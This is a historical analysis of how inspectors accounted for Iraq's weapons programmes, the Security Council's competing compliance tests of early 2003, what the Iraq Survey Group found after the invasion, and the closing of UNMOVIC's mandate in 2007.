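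Iraq's answers about foreign offers were poor. A senior official of its atomic energy commission said he had a file of them and would share it. The person in charge of the file then turned out to be on holiday or on sick leave, and in July 1997 Iraq said that someone had destroyed it for no apparent reason. Iraq claimed to have avoided foreign offers, but one letter the IAEA had contained notes from the commission asking Iraq's intelligence service to get samples from the source.

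Fifteen months after calling the matter essential, the IAEA still had not identified the foreigner, but it said that the open questions should not prevent full monitoring. That was true of the missing drawings. It was less convincing for outside help, because assuming that Iraq knew how to use smuggled uranium would not help anyone find it. A few kilograms in a cellar would be as hard to detect as a crate of mustard shells. The IAEA had no evidence that Iraq had bought smuggled uranium, and it said that preventing such a purchase would depend heavily on international controls.

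### South Africa's reconstructed history

The IAEA had used a similar approach in South Africa, which had also disarmed without international witnesses. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. President F. W. de Klerk announced only in March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. It had also destroyed most of the weapons' technical records.

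Inspectors used the enrichment plant's surviving operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared the result with the declared stock. South Africa went well beyond its legal obligations by letting them visit former weapons sites and question the staff. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete or that the weapons programme had survived.

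South Africa had melted down the uranium from its weapons and kept it, so inspectors could measure it. Iraq had poured its chemical and biological agents into the ground, which left inspectors much less to measure.

The two governments also behaved very differently. The IAEA complained in 1997 that Iraq usually limited its answers to what it thought the inspectors already knew. Inspectors tried to persuade Iraqi officials that volunteered information would count for much more than information the IAEA had to extract. Iraq's nuclear account could still become coherent because the IAEA had seized documents and removed the material, neither of which depended much on Iraqi candour.

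### Why the nuclear file stayed open

In May 1998 the Security Council said it intended to let the IAEA devote its resources to monitoring once Iraq had given "the necessary responses to all IAEA questions and concerns". This was stricter than the IAEA's own criterion, which allowed some questions to remain unanswered. According to the Arms Control Association, some members wanted to declare Iraq free of nuclear weapons, but the United States and Britain resisted because of the open questions. At the end of July the IAEA reported that it could not close Iraq's nuclear file, and the Council rejected a Russian proposal to end the investigation.

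The IAEA's own caution gave opponents of closure some support. It warned that finding "no indication" of banned items did not mean that there were none. Iraq might have hidden centrifuge parts or copies of documents, and monitors might miss a small group of centrifuges or weapons studies done on a computer. In October 1997 the IAEA wrote that its investigation had reached "a point of diminishing returns", but that the agency was not "closing the books". The report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes both phrases. It also quotes Blix, then head of the IAEA, who later recalled general agreement that the nuclear file contained no significant disarmament matters, only "questions" to clarify.

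Inspectors cannot certify absence, and another ten years of inspections would not change that, so this objection is not a reason to keep one particular file open. The United States and Britain had a stronger objection when they pointed to a specific question that Iraq might have answered, such as who had offered help in 1990. But closing the file would not have ended that inquiry, because the IAEA kept the right to investigate the past programme during monitoring.

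The IAEA left this disagreement to the Council, having said in November 1997 that its own role was to report facts.

### What the IAEA told the Council in 2003

On 27 January 2003 the IAEA told the Council that it had "neutralized" Iraq's nuclear weapons programme by December 1998, though it had never claimed absolute certainty. Its written update, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, referred to "no key outstanding disarmament issues" as of December 1998. In its work programme of 19 March, the IAEA dropped the word "key" and wrote that there had been no unresolved disarmament issues.

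The evidence on the old questions had barely changed. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 added nothing significant on weapon design, centrifuges or outside help. The IAEA classed these matters as "questions and concerns" rather than disarmament issues, consistent with its view that they did not prevent monitoring. UNMOVIC, by contrast, kept the old gaps in its accounts on its list of tasks.

The IAEA could therefore concentrate on whether Iraq had revived the programme while inspectors were away. Its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes 237 inspections at some 148 locations, 27 of them new. The known uranium was still under seal. Fewer than a third of Iraq's former centrifuge staff still worked at the company that had succeeded their group. Documents describing a uranium sale from Niger were forgeries, and inspectors found no evidence that Iraq wanted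 certain high-strength aluminium tubes for anything but rockets.

Even in the nuclear account, inspectors could not verify every quantity. Iraq said it had moved 32 of its 228 tonnes of HMX, a powerful explosive that can be used in nuclear weapons, for civilian use. Inspectors resealed the other 196 tonnes, checked the paperwork and found traces of HMX at the declared sites, but they had no technical way to measure how much Iraq had blown up.

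By 17 March the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but it had not finished its investigation. Its work programme gave Iraq two to three months to complete further tasks, mostly providing records, access and explanations for the years since 1998. UNMOVIC's draft work programme had no such deadline. If Iraq kept cooperating, the IAEA expected to give the Council credible assurance within the same two to three months. It said that some uncertainty would remain even then, and that it would therefore have moved to reinforced monitoring.

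## Proposals of early 2003 for judging Iraq's compliance

In early 2003, governments proposed five main tests of Iraq's compliance, with deadlines ranging from ten days to four months. The inspectors expected to need months, but some members of the Security Council were discussing deadlines only days away. The tests differed in what Iraq had to do, who would judge whether it had complied, and whether failure would lead to war. Even if Iraq had no hidden weapons, none of the tests was certain to clear it, and some could hardly have done so.

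### A decision to disarm

In Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, a violation serious enough to call the 1991 ceasefire into question. It gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply. As Squassoni explained in *Iraq: U.N. Inspections for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), a report for the US Congress, the resolution set dates for Iraq's declaration and the start of inspections, but no date for inspections to end.

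False statements or omissions in the declaration, and failure to cooperate fully, would be a further breach. Some governments thought an omission alone was enough, while others also wanted evidence that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors could report on Iraq's conduct, but the Council's members would decide whether it was in breach.

The stricter reading left little room for honest mistakes. Iraq said it had overlooked the 12 empty rocket warheads that inspectors found in January 2003. Even if that was true, a strict reader could have called the omission a breach.

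The United States wanted active cooperation as evidence that Saddam Hussein had decided to disarm, rather than a settlement item by item. In January 2003 the White House cited South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan as models. A good argument for this approach was that a government that has decided to disarm will lead inspectors to its weapons, while inspectors have little chance of finding a well-hidden stock by themselves. George Tenet, the CIA's director, made much the same point to senators on 11 February.

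Squassoni pointed out that the models fitted Iraq poorly. Ukraine and Kazakhstan had inherited Soviet weapons and might never have wanted them, and many people thought South Africa's government had dismantled its own weapons because it expected to lose power. South Africa had also kept its uranium for inspectors to measure.

Iraq's ambassador, Mohamed Aldouri, told the Council in March that Iraq had "taken the strategic decision" to rid itself of these weapons, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016). He asked for time to provide what evidence Iraq could. If Iraq had carried out that decision in 1991, it had no weapons left in 2003 to help prove it.

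Cooperation might not have been enough to show compliance either. Squassoni described a view in which obstruction pointed to hidden weapons, while inspections that found nothing only showed the limits of inspections. On this view, no inspection result could clear Iraq. President George W. Bush came close to this view on 11 March, when he told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, "We know he's not going to disarm." The Iraq Inquiry takes the remark from the diary of Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director.

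Resolution 1441 also required "immediate" cooperation, and by March 2003 Iraq could no longer meet that requirement. In his statement of 7 March, published as *Transcript of Blix's U.N. presentation*, Blix called Iraq's recent initiatives "active or even proactive", but said that they could not count as immediate because they came three to four months after the resolution.

### What Blix thought the open questions meant

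Blix treated Iraq's cooperation and its unresolved accounts as separate matters. On 27 January he told the Council that the UN reports of 1999 "do not contend that weapons of mass destruction remain in Iraq" (quoted in Squassoni). He added that the reports did not exclude the possibility either, but pointed to missing evidence and inconsistencies that Iraq had to clear up before anyone could close the files. So an item could be unaccounted for without existing, but Iraq could not dismiss the question on that ground.

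UNMOVIC's report of 28 February, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003), distinguishes cooperation on "process" from cooperation on "substance". Iraq had done fairly well on process. UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, nearly always with prompt access, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any visit in advance.

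UNMOVIC called the disarmament results "very limited so far", but inspectors would have seen limited results whether Iraq was hiding its weapons well or had none. UNMOVIC's complaint about evidence was stronger. A country with nothing to hide could have named its witnesses in December, but Iraq had taken most of its useful steps only since the middle of January, and UNMOVIC found it hard to understand why it had not started earlier.

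Blix told the Council that the key tasks would take months because, although cooperation could be immediate, verification could not be "instant". A deadline of a few days could therefore test Iraq's willingness to cooperate, but could hardly verify its accounts. The Iraq Inquiry records that he had earlier called three months of inspections "not fully satisfactory", though he left the decision to the Council.

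The United States was wary of his planned list of key tasks. James Cunningham, its deputy ambassador, did not object to releasing UNMOVIC's document on unresolved issues, as long as the list of tasks was left out. One likely reason is that a long list of open issues supported the case that Iraq had failed, while a list of tasks implied that Iraq could still complete them.

### A missile Iraq could destroy

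For the Al Samoud 2 missile, which had flown 183 kilometres against a limit of 150, the Council had a demand that Iraq could complete. By 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles (four of them training missiles), two warheads, a launcher and five engines under supervision. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix told the Council. The table compares this demand with the demand about the anthrax that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991.

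| | Al Samoud 2 missiles | Anthrax from 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Destroy every missile of a type that can fly more than 150 km | Present the anthrax or give credible evidence that it no longer exists |
| Starting quantity | The missiles Iraq declared, which inspectors tagged | Disputed |
| How Iraq could comply | Destroy the missiles while inspectors watched | Find records, witnesses or remains nearly twelve years later |
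| When the work would be finished | When no tagged missile was left | When inspectors and the Council were convinced |

Even with a numerical limit, UNMOVIC could not yet rule on another missile, the Al Fatah, because it needed better data, and it could tag only the missiles it knew about. Iraq could also meet the demand whether or not it was hiding something else. This made the demand fair, but it also made compliance weak evidence of a general decision to disarm.

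### The British deadline and the six tests

On 7 March Britain, Spain and the United States proposed a draft resolution with a deadline of 17 March (Acronym Institute, *Revised Draft of Spain-UK-US Resolution on Iraq, March 7*). Iraq would lose its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by that date that Iraq was cooperating fully and handing over all its banned weapons and all information on past destruction.

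Because the draft used the word "unless", Iraq would fail by default if the Council could not agree. A decision that Iraq had complied would have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, so the United States or Britain could have blocked it alone.

Britain wanted a positive decision to be required. Matthew Rycroft, one of Blair's advisers, told him this was important "so we have the initiative and lock on the process", according to the Iraq Inquiry. The decision mattered because Britain argued that Iraq's failure to take its final opportunity would revive the authority to use force that the Council had given in 1990.

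Several undecided members wanted to know exactly what Iraq had to do. On 12 March Britain offered six tests, which its foreign secretary, Jack Straw, described as "demanding, but deliverable" and "not traps" in *UK 'Six Tests' for Iraq* (2003). In the table, the first five tests come from MEED's *Straw defines six tests for Iraq* (2003) and the sixth from Military Wiki.

| Test | Could Iraq have met it without hidden weapons? |
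|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein admits having concealed weapons of mass destruction and says he will no longer produce or keep them | Yes, if he had to admit only to past concealment |
| At least 30 scientists leave Iraq with their families for interviews | Yes, if they agreed to go |
| Iraq surrenders all its anthrax or gives credible evidence of its destruction | Only if good enough evidence survived |
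| Iraq destroys all its Al Samoud missiles | Yes, and it had begun |
| Iraq accounts for all its unmanned aircraft, including any tests of spraying devices | Largely, though it could not document tests that never took place |
| Iraq surrenders all mobile biological laboratories | No, it could only deny having any |

In MEED's version of the first test, Saddam Hussein had to admit to having concealed weapons. He could have done so truthfully, because Iraq had concealed weapons in the 1990s. Military Wiki describes the test as a demand that he admit to possessing such weapons, which he could have met only by lying if Iraq had none. MEED's version is probably closer to the original, since it comes from Straw's press conference.

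DW reported that Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, described a two-stage process. Iraq would have ten days to prove that it had decided to disarm, and then more time to disarm completely. This division was sensible and compatible with Blix's estimate of months. But Britain included the anthrax account, one of the hardest to settle, among the tests for the first ten days.

Greenstock consulted Dimitri Perricos, UNMOVIC's director of planning and operations, on 11 March. Perricos expected nothing new from the anthrax test, and thought Iraq would answer the demand for mobile laboratories by presenting legitimate facilities. He believed the scientists could leave Iraq in time, but that it would be difficult to interview them in time as well. The Iraq Inquiry reports that he also asked who would judge compliance and what Britain would do "if Iraq gave straight denials".

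Greenstock circulated the tests the next day, while Mexico's ambassador was still asking whether the Council would assess them collectively. The paper left the deadline blank. Blair had told Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, that a full work programme would follow if Iraq passed. The paper's only statement about what would follow if Iraq failed was that Britain "reserves its position".

Officials in Washington worried that Iraq might pass the tests. One American official thought they would be relatively easy for Iraq to satisfy and would not make the United States feel any safer. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, passed on a Spanish concern that Iraq might, for example, produce the 30 scientists. Straw answered that "we might have to take 'yes' for an answer". Powell replied that this was easier for Straw to say than for him to accept.

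Both criticisms had some basis. The tests on interviews and missiles were fairly easy to pass, while those on anthrax and mobile laboratories might have been impossible. But a test for closing an issue has little value if the governments that will act on the result are unwilling to accept a pass. On 12 March Straw himself told Powell that Greenstock had a one per cent chance of success with the proposal in the Council, and a 99 per cent chance "that this would simply be for PR".

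### A work programme without an ultimatum

France, Germany and Russia had set out their alternative on 24 February, in the memorandum that asked UNMOVIC to speed up its work programme. ReliefWeb's *Joint memorandum by France, Germany and the Russian Fed* (2003) starts from the position that nobody had given evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons. The three governments considered force a last resort and saw no grounds for it yet.

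France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspectors to submit a programme of work by 1 March that listed tasks in order of priority and defined precisely what Iraq had to do for each. The inspectors would report every three weeks, and immediately if Iraq obstructed them. They would assess Iraq's progress 120 days after the Security Council adopted the programme, the period that resolution 1284 had set for suspending sanctions. If the Council had adopted it on 1 March, the assessment would have come on 29 June.

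This was the only proposal whose timetable clearly matched the inspectors' estimate. An Iraq without hidden weapons could have shown progress by supplying witnesses, documents and access, but it might still have been unable to complete every task, because the tasks required evidence from 1991.

The memorandum did not specify what would happen if important tasks were still open after 120 days. It stated that inspections "cannot continue indefinitely" but gave no final date. On 5 March the three governments added that they would not let a resolution authorising force pass "in these circumstances", according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 5 March 2003 from the Permanent Representatives* (2003). MEED's *Debate on second Iraq resolution continues at UN* reported the argument of the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, that rejecting an ultimatum gave Saddam Hussein "forever to disarm".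 He was exaggerating, but Iraq had less reason to hurry if missing the deadline had no definite consequence.

The French president, Jacques Chirac, came closest to saying what would count as failure. In a television interview on 10 March, he said that war would become inevitable if the inspectors reported that they could not guarantee Iraq's disarmament. Taken literally, this test was very harsh, because the inspectors had never promised certainty. He probably meant something milder, since he also spoke of the inspectors telling the Council "we can't do any more". In the same interview, he conceded that Iraq would probably not have cooperated more actively without the American and British troops in the region.

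### The Canadian and Chilean compromises

Canada, which was not a member of the Council, tried to combine the list of tasks with a deadline. In a February 2003 paper, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Canada argued that open-ended inspections would relieve the pressure on Iraq, and that ending them early would leave doubt that war was a last resort.

The inspectors would present their priorities, with a time frame for each task, on 28 February. They would then report weekly until 28 March, and foreign ministers would meet three days later. If the inspectors reported "substantial Iraqi compliance", stronger monitoring would follow. If they reported "continued Iraqi evasion", governments could use "all necessary means", the usual diplomatic term for force.

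The Canadian text expressly allowed Iraq to give credible evidence that it had already destroyed its weapons. But it did not cover a government that tried hard to find such evidence and could not. Such a government would not have been evading, but it might not have reached substantial compliance either.

The United States rejected Canada's plan within days because it thought Iraq had already had more than enough time (VOA, *US Rejects Canadian Proposal to Give Iraq More Time*, 2003). Canada later revised the plan to include a resolution authorising force and a three-week deadline, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

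Chile, a Council member whose vote both sides wanted, published its proposal on 14 March. Its president, Ricardo Lagos, had told Blair that nobody would take even a 24 March deadline seriously. Under the proposal, Iraq's leaders would write a letter promising to hand over all banned weapons, which was less humiliating than a televised confession. Iraq would then have up to 30 days to complete five tasks. It would have to let at least 30 scientists travel abroad for interviews, destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles, and explain its drones, its mustard shells and bombs, and the 10,000 litres of anthrax. Chile had dropped the test on mobile laboratories, which Iraq would have found the hardest to pass if it was innocent.

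Summaries of the mustard task differ on what Iraq had to provide. The Iraq Inquiry describes a duty to disclose any remaining munitions "or any documentation to prove their destruction", which Iraq could arguably have met by handing over whatever papers it had. According to Deseret News' *U.S. quickly rejects Chile's Iraq proposal*, Iraq had to prove that it had destroyed all the munitions. An honest government can always hand over the papers it has, but they may not be enough to prove that.

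The table compares the five proposals.

| Proposal | What Iraq had to do | By when | Who would judge | If Iraq passed | If Iraq failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and Spanish draft | Cooperate fully and hand over all banned items and information | 17 March | The Council, by a positive decision | It would have taken its final opportunity | It would have lost its final opportunity |
| British six tests | Complete six actions | About ten days; date left blank | Unclear | A full work programme | Britain "reserves its position" |
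| French, German and Russian memorandum | Make progress on ranked tasks | Assessment after 120 days | The Council, on the inspectors' reports | Not specified | Not specified |
| Canadian paper | Disarm, or give credible evidence of past destruction | 28 March | The Council, on the inspectors' reports | Stronger monitoring | Possible use of force |
| Chilean text | Send a letter and complete five tasks | Up to 30 days | The Council, after inspectors had verified the work | Continued inspections | "Serious consequences", if the Council so decided |

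The British and Chilean lists of tasks were similar, and the main obstacle was disagreement over what should follow if Iraq failed to complete them. France's ambassador told Greenstock that his country had always been interested in benchmarks, but only within the inspectors' work programme and separate from any ultimatum. France, Russia and China rejected the British tests because Iraq's failure would have permitted war. The United States rejected the Chilean text within minutes because failure would not have triggered war automatically. Chile then stopped work on it, partly because of heavy American pressure, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 8 to 20 March 2003*.

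### From "might still exist" to "hidden anthrax"

While the Council argued over how Iraq could explain the gaps, some leaders spoke as though the missing weapons certainly existed. On 6 March, UNMOVIC wrote that about 10,000 litres of anthrax might still exist. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blair told Lagos on 11 March that ten days were enough for Saddam Hussein to start the interviews and "produce the hidden anthrax". Blair's wording ruled out the possibility that Iraq had destroyed it, although the test Straw published the next day still allowed for evidence of destruction.

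Bush had overstated the evidence even more in a speech on 7 October 2002. He said Iraq had admitted making more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other biological agents, and that inspectors thought it had probably made two to four times as much. He called this "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for". The inspectors' higher figures were estimates of what Iraq could have produced. Bush treated them first as probable production and then as an existing stock, without subtracting anything for waste or destruction.

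British intelligence was more careful, at least on paper, to separate gaps in Iraq's account from the claim that Iraq had weapons. *An initial assessment of Iraq's WMD declaration* (2002), by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, lists over 30,000 special munitions and large amounts of growth media among the gaps. Its next paragraph cites the government's published judgement that Iraq had a usable chemical and biological capability, but attributes that judgement to intelligence and does not present the gaps as proof of it.

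The British government also saw a political use for UNMOVIC's document of 6 March. On 11 March Straw advised Blair that it would be "a material help" in arguing that Iraq had failed to cooperate.

At a summit in the Azores on 16 March, Bush, Blair and the Spanish prime minister, José María Aznar, agreed to end the UN process unless there was a fundamental change within 24 hours. Their draft resolution never came to a vote. Rai's *The British Attorney General's Legal Advice, Government Spin and the Iraq War* cites a Financial Times account of the documents put before the British cabinet on 17 March. The finance minister, Gordon Brown, said one of them showed that Iraq had failed the six tests. The Council had not adopted those tests, and only five of the ten days had passed since Britain circulated them.

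## What was found after the invasion and how the file was closed

The invasion gave investigators access to Iraq's military sites and to many of its weapons scientists, who no longer had to answer to Saddam Hussein. The Iraq Survey Group searched from the spring of 2003 until early 2005 with 1,400 experts, according to an American statement in the UN Security Council's *The situation concerning Iraq* (2007). It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but it left gaps in the accounts on UNMOVIC's list of March 2003. The Council ended the inspectors' mandate in June 2007, although those gaps remained.

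### The list against the later evidence

Iraq destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, most of them in July, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), written for the director of the CIA. In late June, an IAEA team had photographed signs that Iraq was hiding uranium enrichment equipment, and Iraqi leaders feared another war. Mahmud Bilal, a chemical weapons scientist, said he was ordered to destroy every hidden chemical and biological munition within 48 hours. When he replied that this was impossible, he was told to use the air force and the missile force. The rush left little time for counting, which helps explain why Iraq later had so few records to show.

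The group relied heavily on Bilal for its description of the destruction and called this a weakness in its analysis. Other witnesses supported parts of his account and the UN had verified some of it, but the group could not physically check his account.

In the table, "partly explained" means that later evidence explains what happened to an item, or removes the main reason for worrying about it, but does not account for the quantity. No item was fully explained.

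| Item | Gap in 2003 | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard shells | 550 | Iraqi officials gave inconsistent accounts of them | Never settled |
| Bombs in the Air Force document | 6,526 | No hidden stockpile found, but no reconciled count of the bombs used | Never settled |
| Biological R-400 bombs | 29 of 157 not recovered; total production unverified | Anthrax in two bombs matched the strain Iraq had declared | Partly explained |
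| Anthrax | About 10,000 litres | Scientists described dumping undeclared anthrax in 1991 | Partly explained |
| Scud propellant | 544 tonnes | No Scud-type missiles found that could have used it | Partly explained |
| Conventional Scud warheads | About 50 | No Scud-type missiles found that could have carried them | Partly explained |

One official told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had kept the 550 mustard shells for future use, but the group could not confirm this. Other sources described an unintended loss, saying that chemical munitions sent forward before a battle often became mixed with ordinary ones and that retreating troops left several hundred behind in the Gulf War. The group searched the forward depots and found none, though looters could have taken them in the twelve years since the war.

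The group's treatment of the 6,526 bombs was inconsistent. It called the Air Force document a sign of further Iraqi deception, yet its summary of the war with Iran repeats the Iraqi figure that the document contradicted, almost 19,500 bombs used. The group found no stockpile, which made the question much less urgent but did not establish whether Iraq had dropped the bombs, destroyed them or never filled them.

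The missile findings undermined the inspectors' inference, based on missing fuel and warheads, that Iraq had hidden missiles. The American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, told the Council in 2007 that the group had found no evidence of hidden missiles, and that interviews and some documents suggested Iraq had kept none after 1991. UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) had also found no evidence that Iraq was making the Scud's special fuel.

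Bilal's testimony also supports Iraq's official total of 75 special warheads, rather than the 100 that some officials' statements had suggested. He said Iraq had hidden and destroyed 20 chemical warheads, which make 75 when added to the 30 that Iraq declared in 1991 and the 25 biological ones. But Bilal was a former deputy head of the chemical programme, so he was hardly an independent source.

The group also found errors in parts of the account that the inspectors had not questioned. The UN counted about 1,024 chemical R-400 bombs that Iraq had sent to its airbases as accounted for, but several sources told the group that Iraq had dropped a small share of them on Shia rebels in March 1991. Iraq had also never declared ten tons of a mustard precursor stored in Samarra. Its officials forgot about it during the destruction and burned it a month later.

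### The anthrax near the palace

UNMOVIC's argument about the anthrax turned out to be mostly right up to its last step. The table compares the argument with what Iraqis told the Iraq Survey Group, as reported in the group's *Bulk BW Agents* and by The Washington Times (2005).

| UNMOVIC's inference in March 2003 | Later testimony |
|---|---|
| Iraq made thousands of litres more than it declared | A former member of the programme said it had made much more, using about 550 kilograms of growth medium that Iraq had reported lost |
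| It made anthrax at a vaccine plant | A former researcher agreed, and a manager recalled the smell of growth medium two or three times a week |
| Production continued into January 1991 | It continued at Al Hakam until the day before the war |
| Iraq moved the agent away from Al Hakam before the war | Staff moved anthrax in April 1991, after the war |
| Iraq had not destroyed the agent, which might still exist | Staff dumped it later in 1991 |

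Rihab Taha, who had run Al Hakam, told interrogators that her staff had stored the anthrax in a bungalow near the presidential palace at Radwaniyah, 20 miles west of Baghdad. She said they later deactivated it with chemicals and poured it out within sight of the palace, on ground surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks.

When Iraq admitted its biological weapons programme in 1995, the people involved decided not to mention the dumping. They told the Iraq Survey Group that their main reason was fear that the regime's officials would find out what they had dumped at the site.

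If Taha's account is right, Iraq's most important claim, that it had destroyed the anthrax in 1991, was true. But Iraq supported the claim with a false story about where it had done so, and the inspectors were right to reject that story. The scientists could not have given a better one without confessing to their own government.

Before the inspectors returned in 2002, Iraq's vice president, Taha Ramadan, gathered more than 400 scientists and warned them of dire consequences if inspectors found anything that delayed the end of sanctions. The regime presumably meant to prevent violations, but the warning also gave anyone who knew about a past violation a strong reason to keep quiet.

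The group did not establish how high in the government the secret was known. It had evidence that Ahmad Murtada, who reported to Hussein Kamal on biological weapons, knew about the undeclared movement and destruction, but he denied it. If nobody above him knew, Saddam Hussein could have ordered complete honesty in 2003 and still been unable to give a true account of the anthrax. American officials had treated such an order as the real test of Iraq's intentions.

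This explanation rests mainly on the memories of people who had already deceived inspectors, and some of them described other dumping sites. One scientist said that Iraq had destroyed three tons of anthrax at Al Azzizziyah. Another source said that one of Taha's assistants had told UN inspectors in 1997 about emptying tanks of anthrax in the desert north of Baghdad. Nobody gave a total that inspectors could compare with the 10,000 litres.

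The Iraq Survey Group thought it very unlikely that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003, but it could not prove that Iraq had destroyed all of it. UNMOVIC's acting chairman, Demetrius Perricos, doubted that Iraqi scientists had deactivated the anthrax before disposing of it. He told the Security Council in 2007 that if they had not, someone might be able to recover the strain from the soil.

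### Old shells and rockets

From May 2004 the group began to receive old chemical munitions, mostly from coalition troops. By the time of its report it had 53.

| Date in 2004 | Number and type | Circumstances | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | 1 155 mm shell | Used as a roadside bomb near Baghdad's airport | Mustard residue |
| 16 May | 1 152 mm shell | Used as a roadside bomb on the airport road | Sarin |
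| 16 May | 10 155 mm shells | Men were trying to bury them in Baghdad | Traces of mustard in a few |
| 16 June | 2 122 mm rockets | An Iraqi gave them to Polish troops | Degraded sarin and cyclosarin |
| 25 June | 17 122 mm rockets | From the same cache at the Khamisiyah depot | Signs of nerve agent in the four intact ones |
| July | 22 122 mm rockets | Also at Khamisiyah | Riot control agent in the only intact one |

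The 152 mm shell caused the most concern. It was a binary weapon, which holds two chemicals that mix in flight to form sarin. Keeping the chemicals apart until then makes them last much longer in storage. Insurgents, who may have thought it was an ordinary shell, had set it off on the ground, so the chemicals had too little time to mix properly.

Iraq had declared only the few binary shells it had tested. According to one report the group received, the Iraqi agency that prepared the declarations had asked the chemical weapons plant how many shells it had tested, but not how many it had made. The group thought only a handful of filled shells could have survived the Gulf War.

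The rockets have a plausible innocent explanation. In 1991 American troops captured the Khamisiyah depot and blew up bunkers there without knowing that some held chemical weapons. UNSCOM could not account for 350 to 400 rockets from the site. The group thought looters had probably thrown them into nearby piles of earth.

Later totals were much larger. A British assessment quoted by the Iraq Inquiry refers to some 545 sarin warheads for 122 mm rockets, recovered in southern Iraq. In October 2014 the New York Times reported that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and aerial bombs between 2004 and 2011.

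A government that hides weapons for later use needs to know where they are and keep them in working order. The weapons the group found were scattered, and most were leaking, burnt, broken or nearly empty. British analysts judged that the sarin warheads dated from before 1991 and were not evidence of a plan to keep usable weapons. They suggested that the warheads might have remained because of poor accounting, loss or abandonment.

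Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy all its chemical weapons, and the finds proved that it had not. But they did not amount to the arsenal that governments had described before the war. The weapons could still hurt people, since insurgents did not need them to work as designed.

### What size of gap is normal

UNMOVIC reported in 2004 that, after the Gulf War, Iraq tried to collect 25,000 chemical munitions it had delivered to its armed forces and could not locate 500 of them, or 2 per cent. Most of the 500 were probably the missing mustard shells. In 1997 UNSCOM found 14 of the missing munitions abandoned at an ammunition depot, which suggests that at least some were lost rather than hidden.

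For Scud missiles, which had serial numbers and a supplier with good records, the gap was 2 out of 819, or about 0.2 per cent. Demolition was much less reliable. Inspectors and Iraqi crews dug up 128 biological R-400 bombs that Iraq had declared destroyed, and 11 of them, or about 9 per cent, were still intact.

A gap of a few per cent therefore seems ordinary for munitions an army has moved in wartime and then destroyed in a hurry. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from one country whose totals nobody fully verified. The percentage also depends on what the missing items are compared with. The 550 shells were 4 per cent of the mustard shells Iraq said it still had before the Gulf War, but less than 1 per cent of the 68,000 it had declared making.

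Even the inspectors had trouble keeping track of material in their own offices. Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007) describes an alarm that August over possibly hazardous chemicals at the UN in New York, which inspectors had apparently brought from Iraq in 1996. Later information suggested the first fears were exaggerated, but the Secretary-General ordered an investigation.

A small gap did not mean a declaration was honest, either. Iraq's anthrax account had balanced to within 5.5 litres, yet it probably left out thousands of litres. If the inspectors had accepted any account with a gap below 2 per cent, they would have questioned the missile warhead account and accepted the anthrax one.

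### Four years outside Iraq

UNMOVIC never resumed inspections after March 2003, but it existed for another four years. At the end of 2003 it had 51 weapons experts and other professional staff in New York, and about 350 trained inspectors on call. UNMOVIC studied satellite images, laboratory samples and old documents, and reported to the Council every three months.

The UN inspectors, who had the mandate to settle the accounts, did not have the evidence that could have helped them most. The Iraq Survey Group held that evidence but had no UN mandate to settle the accounts itself. According to UNMOVIC, the United States did not give the inspectors the group's 2003 interim report, only the public statement about it. Perricos said in 2007 that the inspectors had never seen the interviews, documents or site records behind the final report.

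The war had also created new gaps. UNMOVIC had supervised the destruction of about two-thirds of the Al Samoud 2s, but 25 known missiles remained when it left, and it could not account for 326 engines of the type they used. It had lost track of more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and military uses. Someone had broken into the sealed bunkers at Iraq's main chemical weapons site, so UNMOVIC no longer knew what was in them.

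Before the Council voted, UNMOVIC reviewed its old list of issues. For each one, it considered whether information since March 2003 could help resolve it and whether the item could still be a threat, for example whether an agent would still work. This was a better approach than the original ranking by danger because it took account of later events. But Perricos did not give the Council the full results, and said only that issues "of certain concern" remained in the chemical, biological and missile fields.

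UNMOVIC also wrote a history of more than a thousand pages on Iraq's programmes and the inspections. It first released the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), then put an edited version of the full text online on 27 June 2007, two days before the vote.

In the chapter on lessons, UNMOVIC wrote that Iraq's unsupervised destruction of weapons and records meant that "full accountability and verification would not be possible". UNMOVIC preferred a specific mandate that the Council could adjust as circumstances changed, because both sides would probably exploit a vague one. It also thought inspections depended on unity among the Council's permanent members.

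The inspectors were more positive about monitoring. They wrote that Iraq's banned missile projects of 1992 and 1993 stopped once monitoring was fully working, and that Iraq resumed such work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. This supports the Amorim panel's view that monitoring could prevent new production while old questions stayed open. But the inspectors were judging their own work, and Iraq's poverty under sanctions also limited what it could build.

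### The vote of June 2007

The Council had said in resolutions of 2003 and 2004 that it would revisit UNMOVIC's mandate, and Security Council Report's *June 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) listed that review as still outstanding. Iraq's new government had asked the Council to end the mandate. Britain and the United States drafted the resolution to do so, and the Council met on 29 June 2007.

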